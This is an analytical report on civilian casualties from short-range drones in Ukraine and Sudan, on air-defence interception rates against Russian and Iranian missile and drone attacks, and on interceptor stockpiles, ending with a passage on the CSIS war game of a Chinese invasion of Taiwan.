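In June 2025 the mission published *Deadly Drones*, an analysis of the 3,030 civilian casualties (395 killed and 2,635 injured) that it had attributed to short-range drones up to the end of April 2025. Very few of these casualties occurred in 2022. The monthly number of casualties doubled in July 2024 and kept rising.

Russian attacks on government-held territory caused 89 percent of these casualties. Of those, 62 percent were in the Kherson region, where the Dnipro river forms the front line and people live on the bank opposite Russian positions. The other 11 percent (61 killed and 282 injured) were in territory that Russia occupies, mostly in and around the cities of Horlivka and Donetsk, where drones also hit buses, cars and ambulances.

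For government-held territory, the mission described what many of the victims were doing.

| Where the drone hit them | Killed | Injured | Men's share of casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| On foot, on a bicycle or moped | 83 | 638 | 72% |
| In a private car | 81 | 328 | 72% |
| On a bus | 18 | 141 | 42% |
| In an ambulance or giving first aid | 2 | 34 | 72% |

Ten of the bus passengers died in a single April 2025 attack on a shuttle taking workers to an ore-processing plant in Marhanets. In Kherson, mission staff watched footage of drones following buses on their regular routes and dropping munitions through the roof ventilation hatch, which poor aim could not explain.

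The mission concluded that better targeting technology had "not increased civilian protection". It based this on rising casualties and the circumstances of individual attacks. It did not measure how many civilians a drone attack harms compared with an artillery attack on the same target, so the conclusion is sound as a description of what happened to civilians but doesn't establish that they would have been safer without drones.

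### Why accurate drones hit civilians

Some operators clearly attacked civilians on purpose. In October 2024 a 68-year-old man driving home from shopping in Antonivka, a settlement near Kherson, noticed a drone behind his car and got out. He told the mission that he pulled at his grey hair to show his age and raised his hands, and that the operator then dropped a shell on him. Other operators dropped a second munition on people they had already wounded. Drones attacked ambulances and first responders at least 29 times. The mission judged the pattern in areas such as Kherson to be "consistent with a policy of systematic targeting", but could not establish who ran the social media channels that declared parts of the region a "red zone" where any moving vehicle was a legitimate target. According to EconoTimes, a separate UN Commission of Inquiry went further in October 2025. After examining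 more than 300 kilometres of the Dnipro's right bank, it found that Russian units had deliberately attacked civilians there and classed the attacks as crimes against humanity.

Pilots may have carried out other attacks without properly identifying the target. In some videos the pilot seems to have attacked the first moving vehicle he saw. Soldiers on both sides drive unmarked civilian cars, and some Russian soldiers wear civilian clothes, which makes it harder to identify civilians and breaches the laws of war. The mission also notes that men make up about two thirds of drone casualties in Kherson region but only 50 to 55 percent of casualties from other weapons, and suggests that operators may assume that a man is a soldier. The bus figures are consistent with this, because a pilot who attacks a bus cannot pick out the men inside. But men may be hit by drones more often because they drive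 and work outdoors more than women do, while shells also hit people at home. The age data are similarly ambiguous. People over 60 made up 34 percent of drone casualties and 25 percent of the population, but older people are also the most likely to have stayed near the front.

Ukraine's defence ministry bought thousands of FPV drones in 2023 and 1.5 million in 2024, and Ukrainian factories could build 4.5 million in 2025. If Russia's supply also tripled that year, the 2.2-fold rise in civilian casualties would mean that casualties per drone fell by about a quarter. The toll can therefore rise without pilots becoming more reckless. The drones' range also grew, from about 10 to about 30 kilometres from the front line in roughly a year, which put many more towns and roads within reach.

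These causes reinforce one another. A pilot with one drone a day would probably keep it for a truck, but a pilot with twenty can use one on a cyclist. The coalition in Yemen could likewise bomb single wells once it had cheap guided bombs. But both armies had plenty of drones along the whole front, while the casualties were concentrated in Kherson. This is partly because few other cities of its size lie so close to enemy positions, and probably also because of the orders given to particular units.

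A temporary ceasefire in October 2026 also suggests that civilian casualties depend partly on the orders soldiers are given. Both sides observed it around Oleshky, across the river from Kherson, and while it lasted HRMMU documented no civilian casualties from attacks anywhere in Kherson region, only from mines. Over the whole month, all weapons killed 6 civilians and injured 105 in the region, compared with 34 killed and 424 injured in Kherson city alone in July. HRMMU says only that the ceasefire may partly explain the drop, and drone casualties across the country had already fallen by almost a third between July and September.

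### Sudan

Sudan's army and the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group, have been at war since April 2023, and both attack with drones. *UN Report Details Deadly Civilian Impact of Surge in Drone Strikes* (2026), a UN statement carried by allAfrica, reports over 2,230 confirmed civilian deaths from January to October 2026. Drones caused over 1,630 of these deaths, or 73 percent.

| 2026 | Civilians killed | By drones | Drones' share |
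|---|---|---|---|
| January–June | 1,390 | about 1,110 | 80% |
| July–October | 840 | about 520 | 62% |

The number of people killed by drones in Sudan rose and fell over the year. allAfrica's *Sudan Drone Strikes Killed 306 in Three Weeks* (2026) reports that OHCHR documented at least 306 deaths from drone strikes in the first three weeks of October. If all of them were civilians, drones killed at most about 70 civilians a month from July to September, down from about 185 a month in the first half of the year. In May the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, had warned in OHCHR's *Türk issues high alert on widening Sudan conflict* that drones would let the fighting continue through the rainy season. The fighting did continue, but drones killed far fewer civilians in those months than he had reason to fear.

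Most of the drones used in Sudan are probably not the small kind flown on the Ukrainian front line, and the UN figures do not separate the two. ABC News' *Drone strikes killed over 1,000 civilians in Sudan in 5 months* reports that both sides have launched drones packed with explosives. Reuters' *Drones account for nearly three-quarters of Sudan war deaths this year* (2026) quotes the UN report as saying that drones let the parties strike "far beyond areas of territorial control and front lines", which a drone with a 30-kilometre range could seldom do. Sudan's 73 percent should therefore not be compared with Ukraine's 26 percent. A closer comparison is the half of civilian deaths in Ukraine in 2025 caused by short-range drones and long-range weapons together, although that figure includes missiles.

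The targets in Sudan differ too. OHCHR counted at least 39 drone strikes on markets in the first half of the year, at least 20 on civilian vehicles, 17 on fuel depots or tankers and 16 on health facilities. More than two thirds of the casualties were in the Kordofan region. On 4 March a strike on a market and hospital in Al-Muglad killed at least 50 civilians. JURIST's *Drones strike civilians in Sudan, prompting UN concern* (2026) reports that the UN blamed the army for the strikes in West Kordofan around that time, which killed at least 152. The RSF was blamed for 29 strikes on power and fuel facilities across 11 states between 20 October and 4 November. Strikes by both sides caused the 306 deaths in October.

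One warhead that hits a crowded market can kill as many people as dozens of attacks on cars in Kherson. This may be why drone deaths in Sudan have risen faster than drone attacks. ACLED, an American group that tracks wars, counted at least 2,670 people killed by drones there in 2025, including soldiers. Deaths rose 600 percent from 2024 while attacks rose 81 percent, so the average attack killed almost four times as many people. Larger warheads or better reporting could also have contributed to the increase.

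### What verified counts miss

Both UN counts are minimums, and the gaps are largest where one side keeps investigators out. In October 2026 the mission verified 12 civilians killed and 18 injured in Russian-occupied Ukraine, about 1 percent of the national total. Russian authorities' statements on incidents there that month add up to at least 90 killed and 306 injured. If all those people were civilians, occupied territory would account for about 15 percent of the total. The mission has no access to the territory and could not check most of these claims. Frontliner reports that less public information is coming out of these areas, so a falling count there could mean fewer attacks or less news.

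Evidence about Ukrainian pilots is also limited. The mission could review more than 100 videos from Russian drones over Kherson because pro-Russian channels had posted them, but no footage from Ukrainian drones over occupied territory was public. The 11 percent share could mean that Ukrainian operators are more careful, that the mission sees less of what they do, or both. OHCHR noted in its report on the first half of 2025 that some witnesses in Sudan kept silent for fear of retaliation.

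Counts of dead enemy soldiers that rely on drone video may include some civilians. A local official in Antonivka told the mission that Russians had killed a 71-year-old man as he walked down the street, and that a channel then posted the video as the killing of a Ukrainian soldier.

The death tolls also leave out indirect deaths, which nobody has counted. Bread lorries stopped serving some Ukrainian villages after repeated attacks, and medical teams could not reach some patients. allAfrica's *Drones The Major Cause of Sudan's Civilian Deaths in 2026, Says UN* (2026) quotes the head of the UN team in Sudan, who says power cuts interrupt dialysis and surgery, spoil vaccines and push people towards unsafe water, which spreads cholera.

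### Would artillery have killed fewer?

A count of drone victims cannot show whether drones raise or lower the civilian death toll, because it leaves out the attacks that drones replaced. Armies used to shell front-line towns with unguided artillery, which scatters fragments over people nobody aimed at. A drone that destroys a military truck in such a town probably endangers fewer bystanders than the shells needed to destroy it. But the mission also documented drone attacks on people who were feeding their dogs, and no gunner would fire a barrage at one person doing that.

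The Ukrainian totals give a rough idea of how far drones replaced other weapons. Civilian casualties from short-range drones rose by 2,111 from 2024 to 2025. Casualties from other weapons fell by 706, from 6,372 to 5,666, excluding long-range weapons, which mainly hit cities far from the front. Even if the whole fall came from drones replacing shells and bombs, it offset only a third of the rise.

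The comparison suggests that drones increased harm to civilians, but it is not conclusive. Russia attacked harder in 2025, so without drones its artillery might have hurt more people than in 2024 instead of fewer. HRMMU says that drones had made many areas near the front "effectively uninhabitable", and many residents had left, which reduces the casualties any weapon can cause.

Comparing civilian casualties from each weapon on clear and foggy days in the same towns might be a better test. Some residents told the mission that they waited for fog or cloud before driving, hoping that drone pilots would not see them. Artillery can still fire at known coordinates in fog. Researchers would need to know how many people went outside on each kind of day, because if residents saved their errands for foggy days, artillery would look more dangerous in fog than it is.

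## Interception records from large missile and drone attacks

Missiles and long-range drones caused 55 percent of the civilian casualties that UN staff verified in Ukraine in October 2026. They killed 177 people and injured 1,108, according to *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine, 2026). Short-range drones and glide bombs mostly hit people near the front, but long-range weapons can reach any city, so the number of people they kill depends heavily on how many the defenders shoot down. The salvo equations imply that a defence works well until an attack exceeds a certain size, then fails abruptly. Ukraine and Israel have faced enough large attacks to check this, but most of the interception figures come from the defenders, who have an interest in looking successful.

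### Russia's growing salvos

CSIS's *The New Salvo War* tracked 157 large coordinated Russian attacks from September 2022 to mid-2025. The average attack grew from about 100 weapons in 2022 to nearly 300 in 2025. Russia launched a major strike about once a month at first and every eight days by mid-2025, with gaps as short as two days. On the night of 9 July 2025 it launched 728 drones and 13 missiles. The attacks kept growing in 2026. Kyiv Dialogue, which publishes a monthly analysis of the air war, counted 982 drones and missiles in 24 hours on 23 and 24 March.

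Most of these weapons are Shaheds, which cost Russia $20,000 to $50,000 each, according to CSIS's *Drone Saturation*. Over a third of the drones are decoys such as the Gerbera. Russia can accept losing most of the drones, because even those shot down use up interceptors and keep people awake. Breaking Defense (2026), citing a RUSI study, reported that a typical large attack now opens with hundreds of drones and decoys meant to saturate the defence.

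The table shows how much of this Ukraine has stopped in 2026. The figures up to June come from the database of Marcus Welsch, who writes Kyiv Dialogue's monthly analysis. The November figures come from *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia* (Owl Insight, 2026), which totals the Ukrainian Air Force's daily reports.

| 2026 | Long-range drones launched | Drones stopped | Drones that got through | Cruise missiles stopped | Ballistic missiles stopped |
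|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 4,442 | 83% | 751 | 62% of 61 | 40% of 76 |
| February | 5,059 | 87% | 658 | 64% of 172 | 30% of 118 |
| April | 6,583 | 89% | 722 | 89% of 91 | 17% of 48 |
| May | 7,503 | 91.5% | 634 | 78% of 120 | 26% of 92 |
| June | 5,744 | 90% | 571 | 79% of 82 | 41% of 94 |
| November | 6,421 | 82% | 1,137 | – | – |

Drone interception rates may overstate the share of armed drones stopped because they include decoys. If 35 of every 100 drones are decoys and the defenders stop 90 of the 100, they may have stopped all the decoys but only 55 of the 65 armed drones, or 85 percent. However, some drones that get through hit nothing, a quarter of them in May according to Welsch in *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XVII*.

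### Does volume overwhelm the defence?

In February, Russia launched about 400 drones on each of four nights. According to Welsch's *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XIV*, Ukraine intercepted at least 89 percent of them each night, slightly above the monthly average of 87 percent. At most about 44 drones got through on each of these nights. Ukraine stopped more than twice as many drones on each of them as on an average night that month, when it stopped 157 of 181.

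Larger attacks in the summer gave the same result. According to Kyiv Dialogue's *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol. XVIII*, Ukraine stopped 93 to 96 percent of the drones in major strikes on 15 June, 2 July and 6 July, although major waves by then involved more than 600 drones. Welsch concluded after May that saturation had brought Russia no more success than smaller attacks spread over several regions.

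In CSIS's figures for 2025, the share of Shaheds that hit something rose from below 10 percent to about 20 percent as the salvos grew, but the rise doesn't track the number of drones.

| Period | Drones launched per week | Share that got through |
|---|---|---|
| Before September 2024 | 130 | about 8% |
| March 2025 | 1,100 | about 10% |
| Summer 2025 | 1,100–1,400 | nearly 20% |
| May 2026 | 1,700 | 8.5% |
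| November 2026 | 1,500 | 18% |

The first three rows are based on CSIS's and Welsch's figures and are only approximate, because CSIS counts hits while the later rows count every drone that Ukraine did not stop. Between 2024 and March 2025, launches rose about eightfold and hits about tenfold, roughly what would happen if the defence stopped a constant share. The share that got through then doubled within a few months, while launches rose by a quarter at most. CSIS attributes the doubling largely to new tactics. Russia flew some Shaheds higher, out of reach of short-range guns, and sent others on overlapping routes at staggered times. In May 2026 Russia launched more drones than in any earlier month, but a smaller share got through than in the summer of 2025.

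The data therefore fit a defence that stops a roughly constant share of drones, with the share changing as each side adapts. They do not fit a defence that can stop only a fixed number each night, at least up to about 600 drones. Even without such a limit, the number of hits rises in step with the number of launches.

High interception rates during large attacks are weaker evidence against saturation than they seem. First, Russia aims its largest waves mainly at Kyiv, which has Ukraine's best defences, and spreads its smaller attacks over less protected regions. Interception rates in February ranged from 72 to 94 percent depending on the region and type of attack, so the high rates on big nights may mostly reflect Kyiv's defences. Second, nightly totals don't show how close together the weapons arrive. The 982 weapons in March would average one every 88 seconds if spread evenly over 24 hours,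 but Welsch reports that up to 50 drones can arrive within 30 seconds on the approaches over the Black Sea. A single battery there could be saturated on a night when the national interception rate was high. A better test would compare interception rates in the same city on nights when drones arrived at different densities, but this would require radar tracks that Ukraine's air force does not publish.

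### Interceptor drones and faster Shaheds

Much of the improvement up to May came from interceptor drones, small aircraft that crews fly into the path of a Shahed. By February they accounted for about a third of the long-range drones that Ukraine stopped. They also shot down many smaller craft, and Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine spent three years learning to catch Russian drones* reports that they destroyed more than 33,000 Russian drones of all types in March. Interceptor drones cost far less than missiles, so crews can use them against cheap targets, but they are only somewhat faster than an ordinary Shahed. Welsch notes in *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XVI* that a small error in predicting the Shahed's route is enough to make them miss.

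Russia responded by fitting jet engines to its Shahed drones. Air defences recorded about 180 jet-powered Shaheds in 2025. Russia launched about 1,400 from the start of 2026 up to June, about 1,500 in July and more than 2,500 in August. Kyiv Independent's *As Russia turns to jet-powered drones, Ukraine scrambles for new interceptor tech* reports that on 20 August an overnight bombardment of Kyiv killed 15 people and a steady stream of drones in daylight killed two more.

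A faster weapon, like a larger salvo, leaves defenders less time per target and so fewer attempts to stop each one. An ordinary Shahed drone flies at about 180 kilometres an hour and takes 33 minutes to cross a defended belt 100 kilometres deep, while a jet version flying at 550 kilometres an hour takes 11 minutes. If each attempt took five minutes and succeeded 40 percent of the time, defenders would get six attempts at the slower drone and stop it 95 percent of the time. They would get only two attempts at the jet version and stop it 64 percent of the time.

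The real gap is smaller than in this example, but large enough to explain most of the decline since June. Owl Insight's figures for November include 2,809 jet-powered drones, of which Ukraine stopped 2,062, or 73 percent. It stopped 89 percent of the other 3,612. If it had stopped jets at the same rate, about 440 fewer drones would have got through, leaving a total of about 690, close to the spring figures. h.ua's *Українські сили оборони знешкодили 83% російських БпЛА за тиждень 22–28 листопада* (2026) gives slightly higher official rates for the last full week of November, 77 percent for jets and 91 percent for the others, when jets made up nearly 60 percent of launches. If the share of jets keeps rising, the overall rate will fall even if the rate for each type stays the same.

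Official monthly totals of weapons destroyed are less useful. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026) lists 7,143 Shaheds and decoys destroyed that month, which is 119 percent of the 5,984 launches that Owl Insight's figures imply. The ministry's total probably includes daytime attacks or drones shot down at the front, which Owl Insight's night-time count leaves out.

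### Ballistic missiles and empty launchers

Ballistic missiles are harder to intercept than cruise missiles because they arrive at several times the speed of sound, and Ukraine has few weapons other than the American Patriot that can stop them. Ukraine intercepted 44 percent of ballistic missiles on 15 June, 17 percent on 2 July and none on 6 July. On the same nights it stopped 95 to 100 percent of cruise missiles, which fighter aircraft can also shoot down.

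Saturation alone is unlikely to explain the zero interception rate, because a saturated defence still destroys as many missiles as it has time to engage. Empty launchers would explain it, and Kyiv Dialogue also interprets the rate as a sign of a critical shortage of interceptors.

Ukraine's interception record worsened in the autumn, when it stopped eight ballistic and hypersonic missiles in September, 11 in October and seven in November, as The New Voice of Ukraine (2026) reported in *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months*. The 8 percent rate relies on an estimate by a group of open-source researchers that Russia fired 331 in 83 days, because the Air Force did not publish the number launched. *How can Ukraine defend against 190 ballistic missiles a month?* (Axe, 2026) gives a similar rate of 7 percent for October. By comparison, Ukraine stopped about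 35 ballistic missiles in February alone.

Ukraine blames Washington for part of the shortage. The Financial Times reported that the Pentagon was holding up about 60 Patriot interceptors, including some that European governments had already paid for. NATO denies that anything is blocked. *Ukraine still lacks the Pentagon's approval for missiles against Russian ballistic strikes* (Zoria, 2026) explains that NATO counts missiles its members have bought and that have arrived, while Kyiv is complaining about shipments still waiting for American permission. Both accounts could be accurate, since NATO's count may leave out unapproved shipments.

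But the delay explains only a small part of the low rate. Defenders usually fire two interceptors at each ballistic missile, so 60 would cover 30 missiles. Even if every pair had succeeded, Ukraine would have stopped 56 of the 331, or 17 percent. It would have needed about 265 interceptors over the 83 days, roughly 95 a month, to get back to 40 percent. President Zelensky said Ukraine was receiving 12 a month, about a quarter of what it had received under President Biden.

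### Deaths from the weapons that get through

Ballistic missiles made up about 1 percent of the weapons launched in May but delivered about half of the explosive that got through. Ukraine failed to stop about 68 of them, which carried around 30 tonnes of explosive at 400 to 500 kilograms per warhead. Welsch estimates that all the weapons that got through carried 60 tonnes. An interception rate that counts every weapon equally can therefore rise while the danger to people on the ground also rises.

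Deaths do not follow the tonnage closely either. Kyiv Dialogue found that the explosive power getting through more than doubled from June to July. It put civilian deaths in July at 377 or more, about 29 percent above the UN's first count of 293 for June. The UN's first count for July was higher, at 437, but still only about 50 percent above June's. On the three summer nights when the interception rate for ballistic missiles collapsed, the attacks killed at least 11, 30 and 21 people. The night with the worst interception rate was not the deadliest, which is unsurprising because there were so few nights and the toll depended so much on where each missile fell.

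If drones got through at the November rate in October, about 1,050 of them did, along with about 145 ballistic missiles. The 177 deaths that month then work out at roughly one for every seven weapons that got through. The true number of deaths per weapon is probably a little lower, because this estimate leaves out cruise missiles and counts people killed by debris from weapons that the defence destroyed.

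The UN's count of people killed by weapons also leaves out anyone who dies because the power or heating fails. Russia attacked Ukraine's power grid 5,796 times in the first four years of the war, killing at least 247 energy workers. Last winter it damaged nine gigawatts of generating capacity, and Ukraine had restored about four of them by spring. In October 2026 Russia stepped up these attacks again, and the Ukrainian authorities introduced rolling blackouts.

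Researchers could estimate the resulting deaths by measuring excess mortality in winter, or by comparing cities that lost heating with similar ones that did not. The number could be large even if the effect on each person is small. If 40,000 people died in Ukraine in an ordinary month, and cold and lost medical care raised this by 1 percent for four months, that would be 1,600 additional deaths, compared with about 700 from four months of long-range strikes at October's level. But a 1 percent rise would be hard to detect because millions of people have left the country and the war has disrupted the records.

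### Iran's attacks on Israel

Iran's attacks on Israel provide a second test, against a country with more interceptors and shelters and a more distant enemy. The 2024 and 2025 figures in the table come from Israel. The 2026 rate is calculated by counting every missile that did not get through as stopped.

| Attack | Weapons fired at Israel | Share stopped | People killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | about 170 drones, 30 cruise missiles and 120 ballistic missiles | about 99% | 0 |
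| June 2025 | about 550 ballistic missiles and 1,000 drones | about 86% of ballistic missiles | about 30 |
| War that began on 28 February 2026 | about 650 missiles | about 90% | 24 |

These rates are not quite comparable with Ukraine's. Israel's defences calculate where each missile will land and often don't intercept those heading for open ground, so the interception rate depends on whether these missiles are counted as failures, successes or neither.

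When Iran attacked Israel in April 2024, the launch of the drones gave Israel hours of warning, and American, British, French and Jordanian forces helped to shoot them down. Several ballistic missiles got through, but they struck military bases. Nobody was killed, and the worst civilian injury was to a seven-year-old girl hit by a fragment. This is weak evidence of what the same missiles would have done in a city. In June 2025 Iran fired at cities as well as military sites, and about 36 missiles landed in built-up areas.

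For 2026, the missiles can be separated by warhead type. A single warhead of several hundred kilograms can bring down part of an apartment block. A cluster warhead opens high above the ground and scatters small bombs over a wide area.

| Missiles that got through in 2026 | Number | People killed | Deaths per leaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single warhead | 16 | 14 | 0.88 |
| Cluster warhead | about 50 | 10 | 0.20 |
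| All | about 66 | 24 | 0.36 |

A missile with a single warhead killed more than four times as many people as one with a cluster warhead. This is to be expected where most people are indoors or in shelters, since the small bombs in a cluster warhead rarely penetrate a reinforced room. About three quarters of the missiles that got through carried cluster warheads, perhaps because a defender has to hit such a missile before it releases its bombs. Iran may have accepted less damage from each missile to get more of them through.

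The 2025 figures agree fairly well with the first row, since about 30 deaths from 36 impacts is also between 0.8 and 0.9 per missile. But both averages depend on hits to a few buildings. One missile that hit an apartment block in Bat Yam, south of Tel Aviv, killed nine people in June 2025, nearly a third of that war's dead in Israel. A few more hits like that in 2026 would have doubled the toll, even at the same interception rate.

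The figures also give a rough idea of what the interceptors achieved. If all 650 missiles had got through and each had killed between 0.20 and 0.88 people, the toll would have been between 130 and 570, compared with the actual toll of 24. This assumes the missiles Israel stopped were heading for places similar to those the others hit. Some were probably heading for air bases or empty land, which would make the estimate too high. But people would probably not have kept using shelters so consistently under ten times as many hits, and rescue teams could not have reached every site, which would make it too low.

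### Shelters, warning time and aim points

The number of people killed by a missile that gets through depends on how many are near the point of impact and how well protected they are. Suppose a missile hits a block with 200 residents and kills 10 percent of those outside a shelter and 0.5 percent of those inside one. If nobody reaches a shelter, 20 people die. If 90 percent do, about three die, two of the 20 people outside and one of the 180 inside. The shelters prevent about 85 percent of the deaths, the same share that intercepting 85 percent of missiles would prevent. If air defences also stop 90 percent of missiles, shelters prevent 85 percent of the deaths the remaining missiles would cause, and the total toll falls by 98.5 percent.

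Israel has required a reinforced room in new homes since the early 1990s, and phone alerts warn people to get ready before the sirens sound. The rooms protect against blast and fragments but not reliably against a direct hit by a large warhead. Shelters can also gather people in one place. On 2 November 2026, several bombs struck a school and its underground shelter in Komyshuvakha, in south-eastern Ukraine, where people had come to collect humanitarian aid. Ukrainian authorities put the death toll at 72, and HRMMU has confirmed that dozens of the dead were civilians.

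Shelters help only if people have time to reach them. For a ballistic missile on an efficient path, the flight time is roughly √(2 × distance ÷ *g*), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. The table applies this formula to distances typical of these wars.

| Distance from launch to target | Ballistic missile | Jet-powered drone, 550 km/h | Propeller drone, 180 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 km, such as across the Persian Gulf | about 3 minutes | 22 minutes | 1 hour 7 minutes |
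| 350 km, such as western Russia to Kyiv | about 4½ minutes | 38 minutes | about 2 hours |
| 1,000 km, such as western Iran to Israel | about 7½ minutes | 1 hour 49 minutes | 5½ hours |

Detecting the launch and sending the alert use up part of this time. A family in Kyiv may have two or three minutes to get down several flights of stairs, while an Israeli family with a reinforced room has longer and needs only seconds to reach it. In Kharkiv, about 30 kilometres from the border, the first explosion can come before the siren. The head of the Kharkiv region said Russia launches one or two drones at a time around the clock, apparently to keep the alarm going continuously. This makes the alerts less useful, because people who cannot spend all day in a cellar eventually stop going down.

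Attackers can also make shelters less effective. Some Shaheds now carry about 20 small bombs that explode between two and twenty hours after landing, when people have left the shelters. In Kharkiv, Russian forces have often followed a first strike with a second aimed at the rescuers.

### The Gulf states

In the 2026 war, Iran also attacked Kuwait and other Gulf states that host American forces. These states are much closer to Iran than Israel is, so a ballistic missile can arrive within about three minutes and a cheap drone within about an hour. They also have far fewer reinforced rooms. A single-warhead missile that hit a full apartment block in a Gulf city would therefore probably kill more people than the Israeli average of 0.88.

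The attacker's choice of targets can also lower the death toll. An air base, a port or an oil terminal has few people per hectare, and most of them are workers who can leave when an attack seems likely. Missiles aimed at such places kill few civilians even when they get through, as in Israel in April 2024. If two countries have the same interception rate but one has a lower death toll, the difference may therefore come from what the attacker targeted. Geography also complicates the count, because a missile that falls into the sea off a Gulf city has got past the defence but endangers hardly anyone.

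For these reasons, deaths in the Gulf states are a poor guide to what would happen if an attacker targeted their cities. Damage to their desalination plants, which supply much of the region's drinking water, is a larger risk than the blast of any one warhead. Even a few missiles or drones that got through to the plants could cause indirect deaths, which a count of deaths per leaker would not include. The crowded sky also led Kuwaiti forces to shoot down three American jets by mistake.

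### Spending interceptors faster than factories make them

The low death tolls in Israel depended on large stocks of interceptors, and those stocks have shrunk. CNN reported in July 2025 that American forces had fired 100 to 150 interceptors from the THAAD system, which destroys ballistic missiles at high altitude, while defending Israel in the twelve-day war the month before. That was about a quarter of the American stock. The Pentagon expected to receive only 12 new ones that year, so replacing those fired would have taken at least eight years at that pace. The interceptors fired cost about $13 million each, or $1.3 billion to $2 billion in total.

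The 2026 war used more interceptors. A CSIS survey summarised by Welsch found that the United States had used up to half its stock of some missile types on operations related to Iran. It identified THAAD as the most serious constraint for the United States and its allies because stocks are small and production is slow. Ukraine is most constrained by its supply of PAC-3 interceptors for the Patriot system, which cost about $4 million each. Gulf states also use Patriots, so they compete with Ukraine for the same production. Early in the 2026 war, Zelensky offered them Ukrainian air defence expertise in exchange for interceptors.

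It is less certain how much of Ukraine's shortage the Iran war caused. Welsch links the interception rate's fall to 17 percent in April with the interceptors fired in the Middle East, which is plausible. But the rate rose to 41 percent in June, so some interceptors were still arriving, and the near-total failure in the autumn followed disputed decisions in Washington as well as the drop in stocks. Production would be too low even without the Iran war. The missile analyst Fabian Hoffmann estimates that European NATO states can obtain 400 to 500 Patriot interceptors and at most 100 of the European Aster-30 in a year. At two per target, that is enough for 300 ballistic missiles at best. Russia makes about 960 ballistic and hypersonic missiles a year. Firing two interceptors at each would take 1,920, more than three years of that supply.

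Cheap drones create a similar financial problem. Ukraine stopped 5,284 drones in November. If each had taken one $500,000 missile, the total would have been $2.6 billion for the month. If each had taken two $3,000 interceptor drones, it would have been $32 million. Russia probably spent between $130 million and $320 million if its drones cost what CSIS estimates, though the jet-powered drones cost more and the decoys less. The defender therefore spends far more than the attacker when it uses missiles, but less when it uses interceptor drones, provided that they can catch their targets.

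A shortage of interceptors may not show in the interception rate or the death toll until the stock runs out. For example, a country might have 600 interceptors and face 30 ballistic missiles a week. If it fires two interceptors at each missile and stops 90 percent of the missiles, three get through each week. At Israel's rate of 0.88 deaths per single-warhead missile, about 26 people die in ten weeks. The stock then runs out, all 30 missiles get through, and about 26 people die every week. Deliveries of 20 interceptors a week would postpone this to the end of the fifteenth week, after which about 18 people would die each week.

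An attack saturates a defence when too many weapons arrive within a few minutes, and the defence recovers as soon as the attack ends. Depletion builds up over weeks or months of attacks and lasts until factories replace the interceptors used. Since 2024 there has been little clear evidence of saturation across a whole country, but strong evidence of depletion in Ukraine's defence against ballistic missiles. Russia can also use drones to deplete Ukraine's stocks when it forces Ukraine to fire scarce missiles at them.

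The attacker may also run out of missiles. Iran could not replace its missiles quickly while American and Israeli aircraft were bombing its launchers and factories, which is one reason a defence with limited stocks could hold. Russia's factories are harder to reach, and Welsch found no sign in 2026 that Russia was running low on ballistic missiles.

### What could bring the rates back up

Defenders can stop more missiles with the same number of interceptors by changing how they fire. If each interceptor has a 70 percent chance of success, two fired at the same missile stop it 91 percent of the time. With 100 interceptors against 100 missiles, firing in pairs covers 50 missiles and stops about 45, while firing one at each stops about 70. Single shots save more people overall but leave each target with less protection, so commanders might reserve pairs for missiles heading for a power station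 or a city centre. A crew can also fire one interceptor and fire again only if it misses, but there is seldom time for this when a missile arrives in four minutes.

Larger factories can ease the shortage, but only slowly. In January 2026 the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, agreed with the Pentagon to raise its annual capacity over several years from 96 to 400 THAAD interceptors and from about 600 to 2,000 PAC-3s. At 400 a year, replacing the 150 THAAD interceptors fired in June 2025 would take less than five months. But Ukraine needs interceptors this winter, and the United States and its allies will want to refill their own stocks.

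Ukraine used interceptor drones and better coordination to cut the number of drones getting past its defences from 1,077 in October 2025 to 571 in June 2026, although Russia was launching more. The defence ministry then aimed to intercept 95 percent of drones, a rate that would have let through about 320 in November instead of 1,137. It has ordered 8,000 Octopus interceptor drones, and 27 companies are taking part in a scheme that lets private firms run their own air defence units. Ukraine is also using an automated gun turret, the Sky Sentinel, which detects and shoots down drones without human intervention. It would be an autonomous weapon under the American definition, but this kind probably saves lives with little risk to bystanders. CSIS also recommends lasers, which need no ammunition, though early tests have not shown that they can protect a city.

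Jet-powered drones undid most of that progress within five months. Ukraine already shoots down about three in four of them, and faster interceptors could restore the lost progress.

Ukraine has fewer options against ballistic missiles, because no cheap interceptor can yet reach them. It could destroy them before launch by striking the factories, as it apparently did in February, when at least one of its own cruise missiles hit a missile plant at Votkinsk, in central Russia. Hoffmann doubts that hits on large plants cause lasting disruption unless Ukraine repeats them. Its other option is to limit the harm from missiles that land, by building more shelters and using many small heating and power units instead of a few large ones. Kyiv still relies on three large plants for much of its heat and electricity, and in May its small backup units were still being planned.

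## War games and forecasts of a war over Taiwan

No two great powers have fought each other with modern guided missiles, so estimates of how many people such a war would kill come from expert judgement and war games. In a war game, people play the commanders on each side, and rules or umpires decide what happens to their forces. Many of these games simulate a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, because the United States might fight to stop it.

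### How the CSIS game works

*The First Battle of the Next War* (Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham, 2023) describes 24 runs of a CSIS war game about an invasion of Taiwan in 2026. Players moved aircraft squadrons and groups of ships on a map of the western Pacific, and battalions on a map of Taiwan. Each turn covered three and a half days, and most runs lasted about six turns, or three weeks.

Written rules decided most fights, so the results depended less on an umpire's opinion. The designers used historical parallels where they existed. For example, they based how fast China could unload troops on American landings in the Second World War. For missile attacks, they estimated the odds at each step and multiplied them. A supersonic cruise missile skims the sea, so the ships it approaches have time for only one attempt to shoot it down.

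| Step | Missiles remaining out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| China fires | 1,000 |
| 15 percent malfunction | 850 |
| Ships fire two interceptors at each missile, and each interceptor has a 70 percent chance of success | 77 |
| Jamming and last-ditch defences stop 70 percent of the rest | 23 |
| 10 percent of the rest miss | 21 |

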